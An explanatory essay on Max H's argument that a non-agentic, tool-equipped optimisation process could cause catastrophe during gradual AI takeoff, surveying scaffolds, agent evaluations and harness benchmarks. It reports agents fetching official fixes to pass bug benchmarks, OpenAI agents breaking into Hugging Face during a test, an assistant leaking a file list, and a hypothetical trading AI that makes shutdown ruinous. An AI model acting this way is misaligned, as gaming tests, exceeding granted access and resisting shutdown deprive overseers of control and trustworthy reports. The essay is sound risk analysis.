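# Gradual takeoff, fast failure: how steadily improving AI could cause a catastrophe before a deceptive superintelligence exists

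## The argument and the terms it uses

Arguments that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe usually involve a superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. It misleads its makers, gathers resources and protection for itself, and improves its own abilities until nobody can stop it. In *Gradual takeoff, fast failure*, Max H (2023) argued that a catastrophe may happen before such a system exists. While AI is still improving steadily, somebody may give a much less intelligent program a hard task and powerful tools, and fail to stop it before it wrecks the world.

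Max H calls such a program an out-of-control optimisation process. An optimisation process is anything that searches among possibilities and pushes the world towards those that score high on some measure. For example, a program might try thousands of wordings for an advertisement and keep whichever draws the most clicks. The program needs no goals of its own to do this. An agent, by contrast, models the world, makes plans towards goals and adapts its actions to reach them. Max H claims that the damage does not require an agent.

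The argument comes from a forum post that takes about six minutes to read. Max H published it on 16 March 2023, the month OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, on LessWrong, a site that hosts much of the debate about AI risk. Max H presents the argument as speculation, and the post reports no experiments and gives no probabilities. It has four comments, including one by Max H.

### Takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* established much of the vocabulary, classified takeoffs by how long they last. A fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. The economist Robin Hanson, in a sceptical review of the book on his blog Overcoming Bias, quotes Bostrom's judgement that "a fast or medium takeoff looks more likely".

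*Superintelligence 6*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, lays out the reasoning behind that judgement. Bostrom models the growth of machine intelligence as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve for a given effort. The rate of improvement is the first divided by the second. Bostrom expects effort to rise once AI reaches human level, because success attracts money and attention. He expects it to rise faster still after the "crossover", the point from which the system does most of the work of improving itself. If recalcitrance meanwhile holds steady or falls, the rate climbs and the takeoff is short. This doesn't require a jump, since a rate that climbs continuously gives a smooth curve, however steep.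 A jump would need something more, such as a single missing insight that makes recalcitrance collapse because every other part is already in place.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord, then writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, draw the boundaries differently. They count a takeoff of months, weeks or days as fast and one of years or decades as slow, so an eight-month takeoff is moderate in Bostrom's scheme but fast in theirs.

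In 2018 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher (someone who works on getting AI systems to do what people intend), proposed a test for takeoff speed based on economic growth rather than elapsed time. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, and a one-year doubling means 100%. In his review, Hanson put the world economy's doubling time at fifteen years, which is under 5% a year, so even a "slow" takeoff in Christiano's sense would be an upheaval. The test checks whether the world goes through a period of very fast change before an extremely fast one.

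Past growth has mostly followed that order. Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, searched estimates of gross world product for any doubling in *n* years that had no earlier doubling in 4*n* years or less. He found two apparent exceptions. Between 4,000 and 3,000 BC output doubled in 1,000 years, although it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000. The other falls somewhere between 10,000 and 4,000 BC, around the beginnings of agriculture, and he is less sure of it because the records are sparse. He took the estimates from Wikipedia, and figures for prehistoric output are rough at best, so the finding supports little more than a general pattern of growth speeding up in stages.

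Whether a takeoff counts as fast can depend on whether it is measured by elapsed time or by economic output. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report drafted mostly by language models, point out that capability could climb quickly inside a laboratory before anyone deploys the results. That would be a fast takeoff by Bostrom's measure but would not yet show up in Christiano's. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes a different mismatch. If AI starts as a tiny part of the economy and grows faster than the rest, total output hardly moves until AI is close to dominating it, and then rises sharply, even though the technology advanced steadily throughout.

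Christiano's test also assumes that the economy survives long enough to double. Yudkowsky, the best-known defender of the view that takeoff will be abrupt, told Christiano in a written debate in 2021 that he expects growth to stay at around 5% a year until everybody dies within seconds. Neither doubling happens in that world, and neither has to happen in Max H's if the failure comes early enough. So even if a takeoff is on course to count as "slow", that is no evidence that people will survive it.

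Max H uses "gradual takeoff" for a world in which capability increases smoothly and predictably on human timescales, and adds that those timescales are probably now best measured in months or even weeks. A takeoff can therefore be gradual even if the whole rise takes only months, as long as there is no sudden jump. A hard takeoff, lasting minutes to weeks, is so abrupt that people cannot respond while it happens.

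### Length, smoothness and the speed of failure

Discussions of takeoff often conflate how long the rise in AI capabilities takes, whether the rise includes sudden jumps, and how quickly a failure unfolds.

The word "slow" causes some of the confusion. In *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, Raemon complains that people who follow Christiano use "slow" to mean "smooth", while everyone else, including policymakers, takes it to mean "long". Raemon would prefer the terms "smooth" and "sharp", and weakly expects a smooth takeoff to take less calendar time than a sharp one. This is because developers in a smooth takeoff use AI to build better AI throughout, so each stage shortens the next, whereas in a sharp takeoff nobody applies AI seriously to AI development until near the end.

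The forecaster Ajeya Cotra gives an example of a rise that is both smooth and quick. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, she supposes that AI can automate all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers by 2028, and compares views of what follows. On the fast-takeoff view, progress in physical technology (batteries, materials, spacecraft) changes little for a while and then leaps by what would have been centuries of human work. Yet Cotra notes that a graph of the AI systems' own cognitive abilities would show rapid but smooth growth from 2026 through 2029, so only people outside the AI companies would experience a jump.

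When a takeoff starts is a separate question from how gradual it is. Sarma and colleagues observe that even an aggressive forecast such as *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid AI progress, may fit a gradual takeoff, because reaching human-level AI soon does not imply that progress after that will be discontinuous.

The mathematics of feedback allows steep growth without a break. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) examines what happens when AI helps with AI research, and highlights a class of growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite at a fixed date. If a quantity's first doubling takes twelve months and each later one takes half as long as the last, all the doublings fit within twenty-four months, and the quantity becomes infinite. But if the doublings take twelve months, then six, four, three, and so on (twelve divided by the number of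 the doubling), the times still shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so the quantity stays finite at every date. Ord focuses on the generation time, which is the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop. He shows that growth cannot become infinite at a fixed date unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero.

Whether AI improves gradually or suddenly does not determine how quickly a failure unfolds. A fast failure is a catastrophe that plays out over hours to weeks, and a slow failure builds up over years. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) similarly distinguishes "decisive" from "accumulative" risk. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, which writers in this tradition usually attribute to a superintelligence. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken a society's resilience until a trigger causes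 a collapse from which it cannot recover. Max H's scenario fits neither category neatly because it is abrupt but does not require a superintelligence.

In a 2014 comment on *Superintelligence 6*, a reader gave an example of how a gradual takeoff could include a fast failure. A stock-trading AI arranges its investments so that stopping it would bring financial disaster on a wide range of powerful institutions, and the stakes grow as it takes over more of the economy. Each stage of the build-up could be smooth and last months, but the collapse could take an afternoon once somebody switched the program off or it made a large enough mistake. The commenter thought that a system could do this without general intelligence if it had great skill in one area critical to civilisation, such as finance or warfare, though it would also need to outwit the people trying to stop it, a requirement that Max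 H drops.

The distinction matters because many people regard a gradual takeoff as the safe kind. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs the case for that view, which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has endorsed. On this view, a slow, continuous rise gives researchers time to study powerful systems before the most powerful ones arrive, governments time to draft rules, and everyone else time to adapt. This assumes that anything that goes wrong along the way will be small enough or slow enough to survive and learn from.

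### Catastrophe and existential catastrophe

A catastrophe here means harm on the scale of a society or the world. Kasirzadeh, following Ord's earlier work, defines an existential catastrophe as human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. Bostrom's definition is wider and covers all intelligent life that originates on Earth. Both definitions require the harm to be permanent, so a war that killed hundreds of millions of people would be an unprecedented catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors could rebuild.

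Max H moves between catastrophe and human extinction. The post describes a world that "is wrecked" and "catastrophic damage", while a comment beneath it raises the question of whether people will "survive gradual takeoff" at all. The difference affects what the argument can conclude. Max H holds that the dangers of a hard takeoff often "don't end up mattering" because something else causes a disaster first. This is true only if the earlier disaster ends humanity, or at least ends the development of AI. A lesser disaster might allow AI research to continue, in which case the deceptive superintelligence would still lie ahead. It might also serve as a warning shot, a visible and survivable failure that prompts people to act before a worse one.

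### The dangers that Max H expects to come too late

Max H lists the standard concerns about hard takeoff in shorthand, as "CIS, deception, RSI".

A system is deceptive when it leads people to believe something false because that belief serves its objective. The worry is that a capable system could pass its developers' tests while pursuing an objective they would reject.

"CIS" stands for convergent instrumental subgoals, which are used to explain power-seeking. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) defines them as subgoals that a system pursues because they are strategic advantages for a wide range of final goals. Power-seeking is the pursuit of the most general ones, which are resources, access and protection from shutdown.

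Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is AI improving AI, with each improvement speeding up the next. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes how it could start with a coding assistant that does perhaps 1% of the work of creating a new AI, continue with systems that do 2%, 5% or 50%, and end with one that can do all of it.

Max H disputes none of this and calls many of the concerns "correct and important", but disagrees about what comes first. Max H thinks that even a society that solved every problem of gradual takeoff would probably face the problems of superintelligence a little later. A commenter, Nathan Helm-Burger, agreed with the post but suspected that dangerous self-improvement with no human in the loop was closer than the post implied. In reply, Max H claimed no strong beliefs about the timing beyond "probably after gradual takeoff, assuming there is an after", and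 little confidence even in that.

Max H's argument doesn't depend on malice, and neither does one of the risks in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a classification of ways that AI might cause disaster. The paper lists sudden loss of control as a risk that requires a competent AI but not an intentional one. Its example still starts with a superintelligence that can make plans and carry them out. Max H tries to do without both the superintelligence and a planner with its own goals.

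### The argument step by step

In the post's central scenario, an organisation releases a powerful component, or just a paper explaining how to build one. The component might be a "CoEm" (cognitive emulation), a design that the AI company Conjecture proposed for systems that reason in roughly human ways and within human-like limits. It might also be a world model, software that predicts what will follow from an action. DeepMind's MuZero uses such a model to play Go, and Max H imagines a version that works on real-world domains. Individually, the components are well understood and perform at or below human level.

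A careless organisation, or one programmer, then connects them to various tools and wraps them in a simple tree search, which explores branching sequences of actions and picks the branch with the best predicted result. The programmer gives this system a difficult task. It does useful things, so the programmer adds more tools and computing power and leaves it running for longer. At some point it does something dangerous, just as any program controlling powerful machinery can have a bug or behave in ways its programmer did not foresee. Max H adds that exotic components may be unnecessary, and that "GPT-6 or Llama-1T" would probably do if people were careless enough. In 2023, those names stood for large language models nobody had yet built.

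Max H does not number the steps, but the reasoning rests on six premises.

1. **Capability rises smoothly over months.** Models keep getting better at a pace that people can follow, so there is a period in which systems are powerful but not yet superintelligent. Max H means the scenario to be plausible whether that period is short or long.

2. **Simple programs that join models to tools are far more capable than the models alone.** Such a program is a scaffold: ordinary software that calls a model repeatedly, gives it tools and memory, and feeds its outputs back to it. Max H's main example is LangChain, an open-source library for chaining calls to a language model. Gains from better scaffolds stack on top of gains from better models, and the code that joins the parts may be trivial next to the models themselves.

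3. **Such systems can be dangerous without agency, deception or power-seeking.** A stack of well-understood parts may gain power in conceptually straightforward ways, and people may still fail to foresee everything that it will do.

4. **The systems are useful, so people give them more tools, computing power and time, and some operators will not stop them.** The first ones will plausibly stop when somebody presses Ctrl+C, the keystroke that ends a running program. Max H thinks it unlikely that everyone able to run them will want to refrain, or will even try to end them in time, given how many developers already like to let their programs run and see what happens.

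5. **One of them does catastrophic harm.**

6. **Alignment research and regulation come too late.** Max H doubts that alignment research will move fast enough to head off the danger through some "pivotal use", meaning a use of AI decisive enough to change the whole situation. Nor does Max H expect governments to succeed in preventing people from building and running the tools.

The conclusion is that a runaway optimisation process may wreck the world during a gradual takeoff, before a deceptive, power-seeking or self-improving superintelligence exists.

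The post can be read as making a weaker or a stronger claim. Max H introduces the scenario as one class among "lots of scenarios", which requires only that the six premises be possible together. Later, Max H writes that the program "will" eventually do something dangerous and that restraint, research or regulation is "unlikely" to prevent the outcome. This stronger claim requires the six premises to be jointly probable. If each had an 80% chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance of all six holding would be only about 26%. Max H gives no figures for estimating the actual probability.

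Max H also supports some premises better than others. As evidence that scaffolds are powerful, Max H can point to software that people were already using in March 2023, and as evidence that operators are careless, to the habits of those users. The premise about catastrophic harm has no comparable evidence. The post's overview promises "concrete disaster scenarios", but the story breaks off when the program does "something dangerous". Max H does not say what the program does, what it has access to, how the damage spreads from one machine or company to a whole society, or why nobody contains it once it becomes visible. Max H also does not say how long the "fast" failure in the title would take, though operators would have many more chances to stop the program if it took months rather than an hour. Many programs have been dangerous without causing a global catastrophe, so the conclusion depends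 most on the step from danger to catastrophe, which Max H argues for least.

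## How tools and simple programs extend a model, and who runs them

A language model takes in text and produces more text. It cannot open a file, send an email or recall yesterday's work unless another program does so on its behalf. Max H's argument assumes that simple scaffolds fill these gaps (the second premise) and that careless operators leave them running (the fourth). People were already building scaffolds in March 2023, so both premises can now be tested against more than three years of experience.

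### How a scaffold works

Most scaffolds run the same basic loop. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) describe one they built at METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own.

1. The scaffold sends the model a prompt that states a goal, such as "set up a Bitcoin wallet", and lists the actions available.
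2. The model writes out some reasoning and names its next action. It can also split off part of the task and hand it to a fresh copy of itself.
3. The scaffold carries out the action, for example by running a piece of code or opening a web page.
4. The scaffold adds the action and its outcome to the prompt, stores anything too long in a file, and calls the model again.
5. The loop ends when the model reports that it has finished, or when it gets stuck.

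Many scaffolds add a check after the third step. If the model has written a program, the scaffold runs tests on it. If the tests fail, the scaffold sends the error message back to the model with an instruction to try again.

Writing a scaffold doesn't take much programming. Max H points out that a single developer did most of the work on LangChain, while training GPT-4 took a large team. Scaffolds also benefit from model improvements that have little to do with intelligence. GPT-4 could take in about fifty pages of text at once, eight times as much as GPT-3, and a newer version of GPT-3.5 cost a tenth as much to run as its predecessor. Someone who asks a chatbot one question barely notices the price, but it matters a great deal to someone running a program that calls the model hundreds of times.

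### Errors, checks and retries

Long tasks are hard because errors accumulate. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, each step succeeds 99% of the time, and any failure ruins the result. The chance of finishing is 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 37%. If each step succeeds only 90% of the time, the chance falls below one in 30,000.

Checking and retrying can offset a model's errors without improving the model itself. If a step succeeds only one time in five, but the scaffold can try it 20 times and has a checker that reliably recognises success, the chance that all 20 tries fail is 0.8 to the power of 20, or about 1%. The step therefore succeeds about 99% of the time. In the 100-step task, where each step succeeds 99% of the time, allowing one retry per step cuts each step's failure rate to 1 in 10,000. The whole task then succeeds about 99% of the time.

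The calculation assumes a reliable checker. Suppose instead that the checker passes every right answer but also one wrong answer in ten. At the step the model gets right one time in five, each try has a 20% chance of producing a right answer that passes and an 8% chance of producing a wrong answer that passes. About 29% of the answers that pass are then wrong, and extra tries do not lower that share.

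It also assumes that the tries are independent and that failed ones do no harm. A model that has misunderstood the task may fail in the same way 20 times. A scaffold can discard a bad draft of code, but it cannot take back a payment or an email.

A scaffold helps a model most when there is an accurate test that is easy to run and a failed attempt can be undone, as in programming, formal mathematics and puzzles. There is no such test for whether a business plan is sound or how a rival government will react to a threat, at least until the results come in. This limits how far simple scaffolds can extend a model in the open-ended tasks that Max H has in mind. But it doesn't make them safe, because a scaffold with a weak checker will carry on from a bad result as if it were good.

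Even an accurate test covers only what its designers thought to measure. A test suite for bug fixes, for example, will pass a copied fix as well as an original one. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran models on a set of real software bugs and had to discard their early runs because, in 71% of the trials with the DeepSeek and Qwen models, the model had used its web access to fetch the official fix.

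### Searching through predicted futures

The tree search in Max H's central scenario is a stronger design than this loop. Given a description of the current situation, the surrounding program uses the world model to predict the likely result of each possible action. It repeats this from each predicted result, has another component score the results, and drops the branches that score badly. Then it carries out the first action on the best branch, observes what happens, and starts again.

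Each component can be harmless by itself. A world model only predicts what would happen after a given action, and the scoring component only returns a number. The system's power comes from comparing a very large number of possible futures and acting on the best. With ten possible actions at each step, there are a million sequences of six steps. Max H argues that such a system, given a rich enough set of tools, could outdo "even the best-equipped humans" at real-world tasks.

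That depends on the quality of the predictions. A world model that is right 95% of the time about each step is right about all of a ten-step sequence only 60% of the time. A Go program can correct its predictions over millions of practice games, but nobody can replay an economy to correct predictions about it. The search also tends to favor branches where the world model is wrong, because an overoptimistic prediction raises a branch's score. A system like this could fail by acting on a bad plan that it rated highly, which fits the ordinary kind of malfunction Max H describes. But these errors also make the system less formidable than the post suggests.

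Researchers built a partial version within months. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes Language Agent Tree Search, which has a language model propose several actions, estimate their value and explore the promising ones further. On a set of programming problems, GPT-3.5 with this search did better than GPT-4 with a basic prompt, although GPT-4 took roughly ten times as much computing power to train. The search used about 80 times as much computing power per problem as a single answer, because it tried five options at each of eight levels and called the model twice for each option. It also ran the code it was considering instead of predicting what it would do. That works for programming, where a failed experiment does no harm, but not for most of the real-world domains in Max H's story.

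### The agents of 2023

Within weeks of Max H's post, the game designer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT and the venture capitalist Yohei Nakajima released BabyAGI. Both programs had GPT-4 break a goal into smaller tasks, put them in order, carry them out and store the results. AutoGPT could also browse the internet. In April 2023 it was the most popular project on the code-sharing site GitHub.

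People asked these programs to research markets, run businesses and end world hunger. On AutoGPT's chat server, a favourite trial task was to make paperclips, a joke about a well-known thought experiment in which an AI with that goal destroys the world. Somebody also instructed a copy of AutoGPT, called "ChaosGPT", to destroy humanity. AutoGPT normally needed the user's approval before each action, but not in its "continuous mode". The documentation warned that this mode might run forever or do things the user would not have authorised, and told users to press Ctrl+C to stop it. Max H had guessed that people would let their programs run and see what happened, and he was right almost immediately.

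The programs achieved very little. They got stuck in loops, strayed from the task or left it half finished. Some people found them useful for market research, but GPT-4 could do much of that without a scaffold.

More careful tests gave similar results. Kinniment and colleagues gave four agents, three based on GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude, twelve tasks that ranged from finding a password in a set of files to stealing a student's login details with a fake email (the student had agreed to take part, and the researchers intercepted the emails). The agents completed only the easiest tasks. In the fake email task, one agent took more than a hundred actions with almost no human help. But when it delegated the background research, it didn't mention that the target was at Harvard. The research it got back was about a different person with the same name, and no step in the loop checked for this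 before the agent based its email on those results.

Kinniment and colleagues warned that their results did not set an upper limit on what the models could do, since a better scaffold or further training might improve them. Davidson and colleagues estimated the size of such improvements as a "compute-equivalent gain", which is how many times more computing power developers would need in training to improve the model itself by the same amount. For example, one team trained a second model to rate 100 candidate answers to a maths problem, then submitted the one it rated highest. This let a small model beat one that had taken 26 times as much computing power to train, so the gain was more than 26.

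Most of the techniques in the survey improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. Adding them usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Davidson and colleagues concluded that many more people could advance AI capabilities this way than by training a leading model from scratch, which supports Max H's second premise.

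The estimates are rough, however. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single figure. Many of the gains also applied to only one kind of task, whereas more training tends to improve a model on all kinds. Most of the techniques were not scaffolds in Max H's sense, since the survey also covered prompts, extra training data and ways of choosing between answers. It singled out three scaffolding techniques but had enough data to estimate a gain only for agents. That gain was more than ten on the programming problems above.

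### One model in different scaffolds

The cleanest way to test what a scaffold contributes is to keep the model fixed and change the software around it, which many researchers call a "harness". One such test, in September 2026, used ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games in which players have to work out the rules and the goal for themselves. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in one that used OpenAI's own method of managing the model's memory.

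The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. OpenAI's harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the history when it grows too long. The higher-scoring run also cost less, about $19,000 for the whole test compared with $26,000. Even with its reasoning setting turned off, Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness, far above its best result in the standard one.

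Many reports compare the 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which corrects its own coverage, explains that the older model's score came from the standard harness, so the comparison mixed a change of model with a change of harness. Within the standard harness, moving from Sol to Astra added about 55 percentage points, and changing the harness then added another 37, which is the kind of stacking Max H predicted.

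Still, part of the second gain came from removing a handicap. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that the standard harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. With both problems fixed, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra are consistent with this finding. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claims a still larger gain, with a score of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, compared with the model's official 30.16%. This is a vendor's figure for its own product, and the two scores may not cover the same games.

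In programming, the choice of scaffold now seems to matter much less. Liu and Han ran seven models through three popular coding harnesses and, unlike most earlier researchers, also repeated runs with nothing changed. On a set of 45 hard tasks, switching harness changed the outcome for 13%, the same share as running the same harness again. Switching to a different model changed 26%. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) gives a similar result for three models and three scaffolds on 642 tasks. Differences between the tasks explained 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7%, and the scaffold 0.3%.

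Some combinations of harness and model worked unusually well or badly. OpenCode trailed the other harnesses by 8 to 9 points with one of the Qwen models, apparently because it stopped whenever the model's answer exceeded a length limit. With a DeepSeek model, it led another harness by 14 points on the hard tasks. *Position* (2026), which argues that coding benchmarks don't separate the model's performance from the effects of the software around it, cites swings of 4 to 10 points for Claude Opus 4.5. The scaffold often affects how much text the model processes more than how often it succeeds. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found differences of 0 to 8 points in success rates, but up to a fortyfold difference in the amount of text the model processed per solved task.

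The coding results compare one scaffold with another, while Max H's claim compares a scaffold with none, so the results don't contradict it. Every scaffold in these studies lets the model read files, run commands and see the results, and the model could not do the work without that. The simplest of Liu and Han's three, mini-SWE-agent, has a single tool for typing commands. Across four models on a larger set of tasks, its average success rate was within about one percentage point of that of Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial product. So a scaffold makes a huge difference when it supplies something the model lacks, such as tools or memory, but more elaborate engineering often adds little. This fits Max H's remark that the code joining the parts may be trivial. It offers less support for the idea that outside programmers will keep adding large gains.

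### When developers train the abilities into the model

Scaffolds may also be losing importance because developers now train models to do much of what outside software had to do in 2023, when it kept track of a model's plan, broke up its task and caught its mistakes. OpenAI trains its models to work with retained reasoning and summaries of long histories, the same features that made a large difference on ARC-AGI-3.

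The gap in scores between scaffolds also seems to have narrowed as models improved. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects scores on a standard set of coding tasks. GPT-4o (2024) scored from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the scaffold. Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%, and some of that gap may come from the difference between the two versions. This evidence is only suggestive, because models that already solve most of the tasks have less room to improve.

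A capable model can write its own supporting software. When ARC Prize let Astra run code while playing games, the model built a new set of tools for each one. For a maze with moving guards, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat, predict the patrols, and check those predictions against what it saw. These programs resemble the parts that Max H expected a programmer to connect, and the result is similar to a story by the LessWrong writer Veedrac about a model that writes its own scaffold. ARC Prize cautions that the games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike the real world.

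If the objection is right, the combined system is no weaker, because an ability has the same effects whether it comes from the model or from the code around it. What changes is who adds the ability, and when. Max H imagines laboratories improving the models while thousands of outsiders improve the scaffolds, so somebody may assemble a system far more capable than anything the model's developer tested. If most of the ability is already in the model, the developer has a better chance of finding it before release. Davidson and colleagues proposed that developers apply safety measures well before a model reaches a dangerous level, to leave a margin for later enhancements. That margin could be smaller if outsiders can add less.

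On the other hand, the operator now needs less skill. In 2023, anyone who wanted a powerful agent had to struggle with AutoGPT. By 2026, a good model with a single command-line tool was enough for difficult work. On the hard tasks in Liu and Han's study, which human annotators judged would take a programmer at least an hour, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 to 38 out of 45 for around 40 cents per attempt. The second premise is therefore sound in its basic form, that a simple program can make a model much more capable. As this becomes easier, the outcome depends more on who runs the programs.

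### Who runs these systems, and how carefully

The best-known successor to AutoGPT is OpenClaw, a free personal assistant that people control through chat apps such as WhatsApp. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian software engineer, built the prototype in an hour by connecting WhatsApp to Claude. TechTarget's *OpenClaw and Moltbook explained* reports that the project launched in November 2025 and had over 200,000 GitHub stars by early February 2026. Stars are bookmarks, so they measure interest rather than use. The program runs on the user's machine with the user's permissions, and it can run commands, read files and operate a web browser without anybody approving each step. Development continued in October 2026, when OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026) announced new chat and automation features.

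OpenClaw is useful because of the access people give it, which is the incentive in Max H's fourth premise. Sims writes in *OpenClaw (formerly Clawdbot) can manage your entire digital life* that it needs unrestricted access to files, apps and login details to perform all its functions, and that some users have also given it their credit card details. The security company Token found it in use at one-fifth of its clients, possibly without their IT departments' approval. OpenClaw also works on a schedule, so it can continue long tasks while its owner is away.

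Many users set up OpenClaw badly. TechRadar's *How to safely experiment with OpenClaw* reports that researchers found nearly a thousand installations that anyone on the internet could reach without a password. More than 17,500 installations were exposed to a flaw, since fixed, that let an attacker take over the machine with one click. About a fifth of the add-ons in the project's public library were malicious. OpenClaw's security adviser, Jamieson O'Reilly, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *What CISOs Should Know (And Do) About OpenClaw* that he would "by no means" give an OpenClaw agent unfettered access to his business.

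Most of these dangers involve an attacker, but Max H's scenario needs only an accident, and OpenClaw has had accidents too. *Your assistant, your machine, your risk* (Padmanabhan, 2026) describes a user who casually asked the assistant to list the files in a folder. The assistant posted the entire list to a group chat. This is a small example of what Max H calls behaviour "unforeseen by the programmers", and it came from a correct response to a vague request.

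These reports don't show what proportion of users are careless, but Max H's argument doesn't depend on it being large. Suppose that 10,000 people run one kind of program, and each has a one in a thousand chance of leaving it running after it starts to misbehave. If those chances are independent, at least one person will almost certainly do so. With 1,000 people, the probability is still about 63%. Failing programs also don't necessarily stop by themselves. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the typical failed attempt produced 1.6 to 2 times as much text as a successful one.

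Two other things make it more likely that somebody will stop a runaway assistant. It usually harms its owner first, and an owner who is losing files or money has a strong reason to switch it off. Many users also reach their model through a company's servers, so the company can cut off a program even if the owner does nothing. Open-weight models lack this second safeguard because anyone can download and run them. OpenClaw works with those models too, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that it can run entirely offline.

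In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed models in capability by about four months. On that estimate, a company that keeps a dangerous ability on its own servers has about four months before people can get something similar without its permission.

The delay is longer for somebody with one ordinary computer, because the largest open-weight models need much more powerful hardware. Liu and Han ran two smaller Qwen models on their own equipment. The models solved between 10 and 20 of the 45 hard tasks, at best about half as many as Claude Opus 5.5. The gap was narrower on a larger set of mostly easier tasks, where the Qwen models solved 67% to 79% and Opus solved more than 93%.

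### The careless individual and the laboratory

Max H's story begins with "a careless organization or even an individual programmer", but these are very different operators. Plenty of evidence shows that individuals are careless, but they tend to have limited money, weaker models or models that a company can switch off, and little access beyond their own accounts. One person's assistant can empty a bank account or delete a company's files, but it would have to spread or gain more access before it could harm a whole society.

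Unlike hobbyists, a leading AI laboratory has the strongest models months before anyone else, enough computing power to run thousands of copies at once, and reasons to switch off safeguards to find out what a model can do. It also employs people to watch for trouble, so hobbyists who leave passwords off their assistants are a poor guide to how a laboratory behaves. But expertise doesn't guarantee safety. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test of their hacking skills.

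The fourth premise is strongest when applied to people with the least powerful systems, but the argument requires a careless operator to run a very capable one. This could happen if powerful models become cheap enough for careless people to run, or if a well-resourced organisation makes a serious mistake.

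## Optimisation without an agent

Max H's third premise is that a very capable system in the hands of a careless operator could do great damage without agency, deception or power-seeking. Max H writes that the assembled program "may not behave particularly agentically". Whether the premise is plausible depends on what an agent is, and on how much agency a program needs to change the world in ways people don't want.

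### Search, scores and the parts of an agent

Yudkowsky proposed measuring the strength of an optimisation process by how rare its results are. The measure, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of 1/p, where p is the fraction of all possible outcomes that score at least as well as the one the process reached. A program that picks the best of 1,024 advertisements achieves about 10 bits of optimisation, and one that picks the best of a million achieves about 20.

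This measure doesn't refer to goals, plans or understanding. It also doesn't measure danger, which depends on what the possibilities are. Twenty bits of optimisation applied to the wording of an advertisement produce a catchy advertisement, but the same amount applied to sequences of bank transfers could ruin somebody.

Agency is harder to define. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions from computer science. The loosest, from Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook, counts as an agent anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, so a thermostat qualifies. Franklin and Graesser's 1997 definition also requires the system to pursue "its own agenda" over time, which a thermostat arguably doesn't do, since a householder sets the temperature. Under Shavit and colleagues' 2023 definition,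 an agentic system takes actions that keep contributing to a goal over a long period, without anyone having specified its behaviour in advance.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat agency as a matter of degree, with four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Their account doesn't require human-like mental states. A robot can cross a room and do complicated things there without human-like beliefs about it. *Active Inference* (2026) argues that even autonomy has several dimensions, so ranking systems on a single scale will mislead.

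For Max H's premise, it is more useful to divide agency into five parts. The first is a world model, like the one Max H's tree search relies on. The second is a goal, which is an outcome that the system's behaviour keeps moving towards. The third is planning, which means comparing actions by their predicted results before taking one. The last two are adaptation, which means changing course when circumstances change, and persistence, which means continuing over time with some record of what has happened.

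| | World model | Goal or score | Planning | Adaptation | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | None | A set temperature | None | One response to one reading | Runs continuously |
| Natural selection | None | Reproductive success, though nobody chose it | None | Yes, over generations | Yes |
| Recommender system | Predicts what each user will click or watch | Clicks or viewing time | Usually one item at a time | Yes, as new data arrive | Yes |
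| Route planner | Map and traffic data | A short journey | Yes | Recalculates after a wrong turn | Until the journey ends |
| Computer worm | Almost none | More copies of itself | None | Very little | Yes, through its copies |
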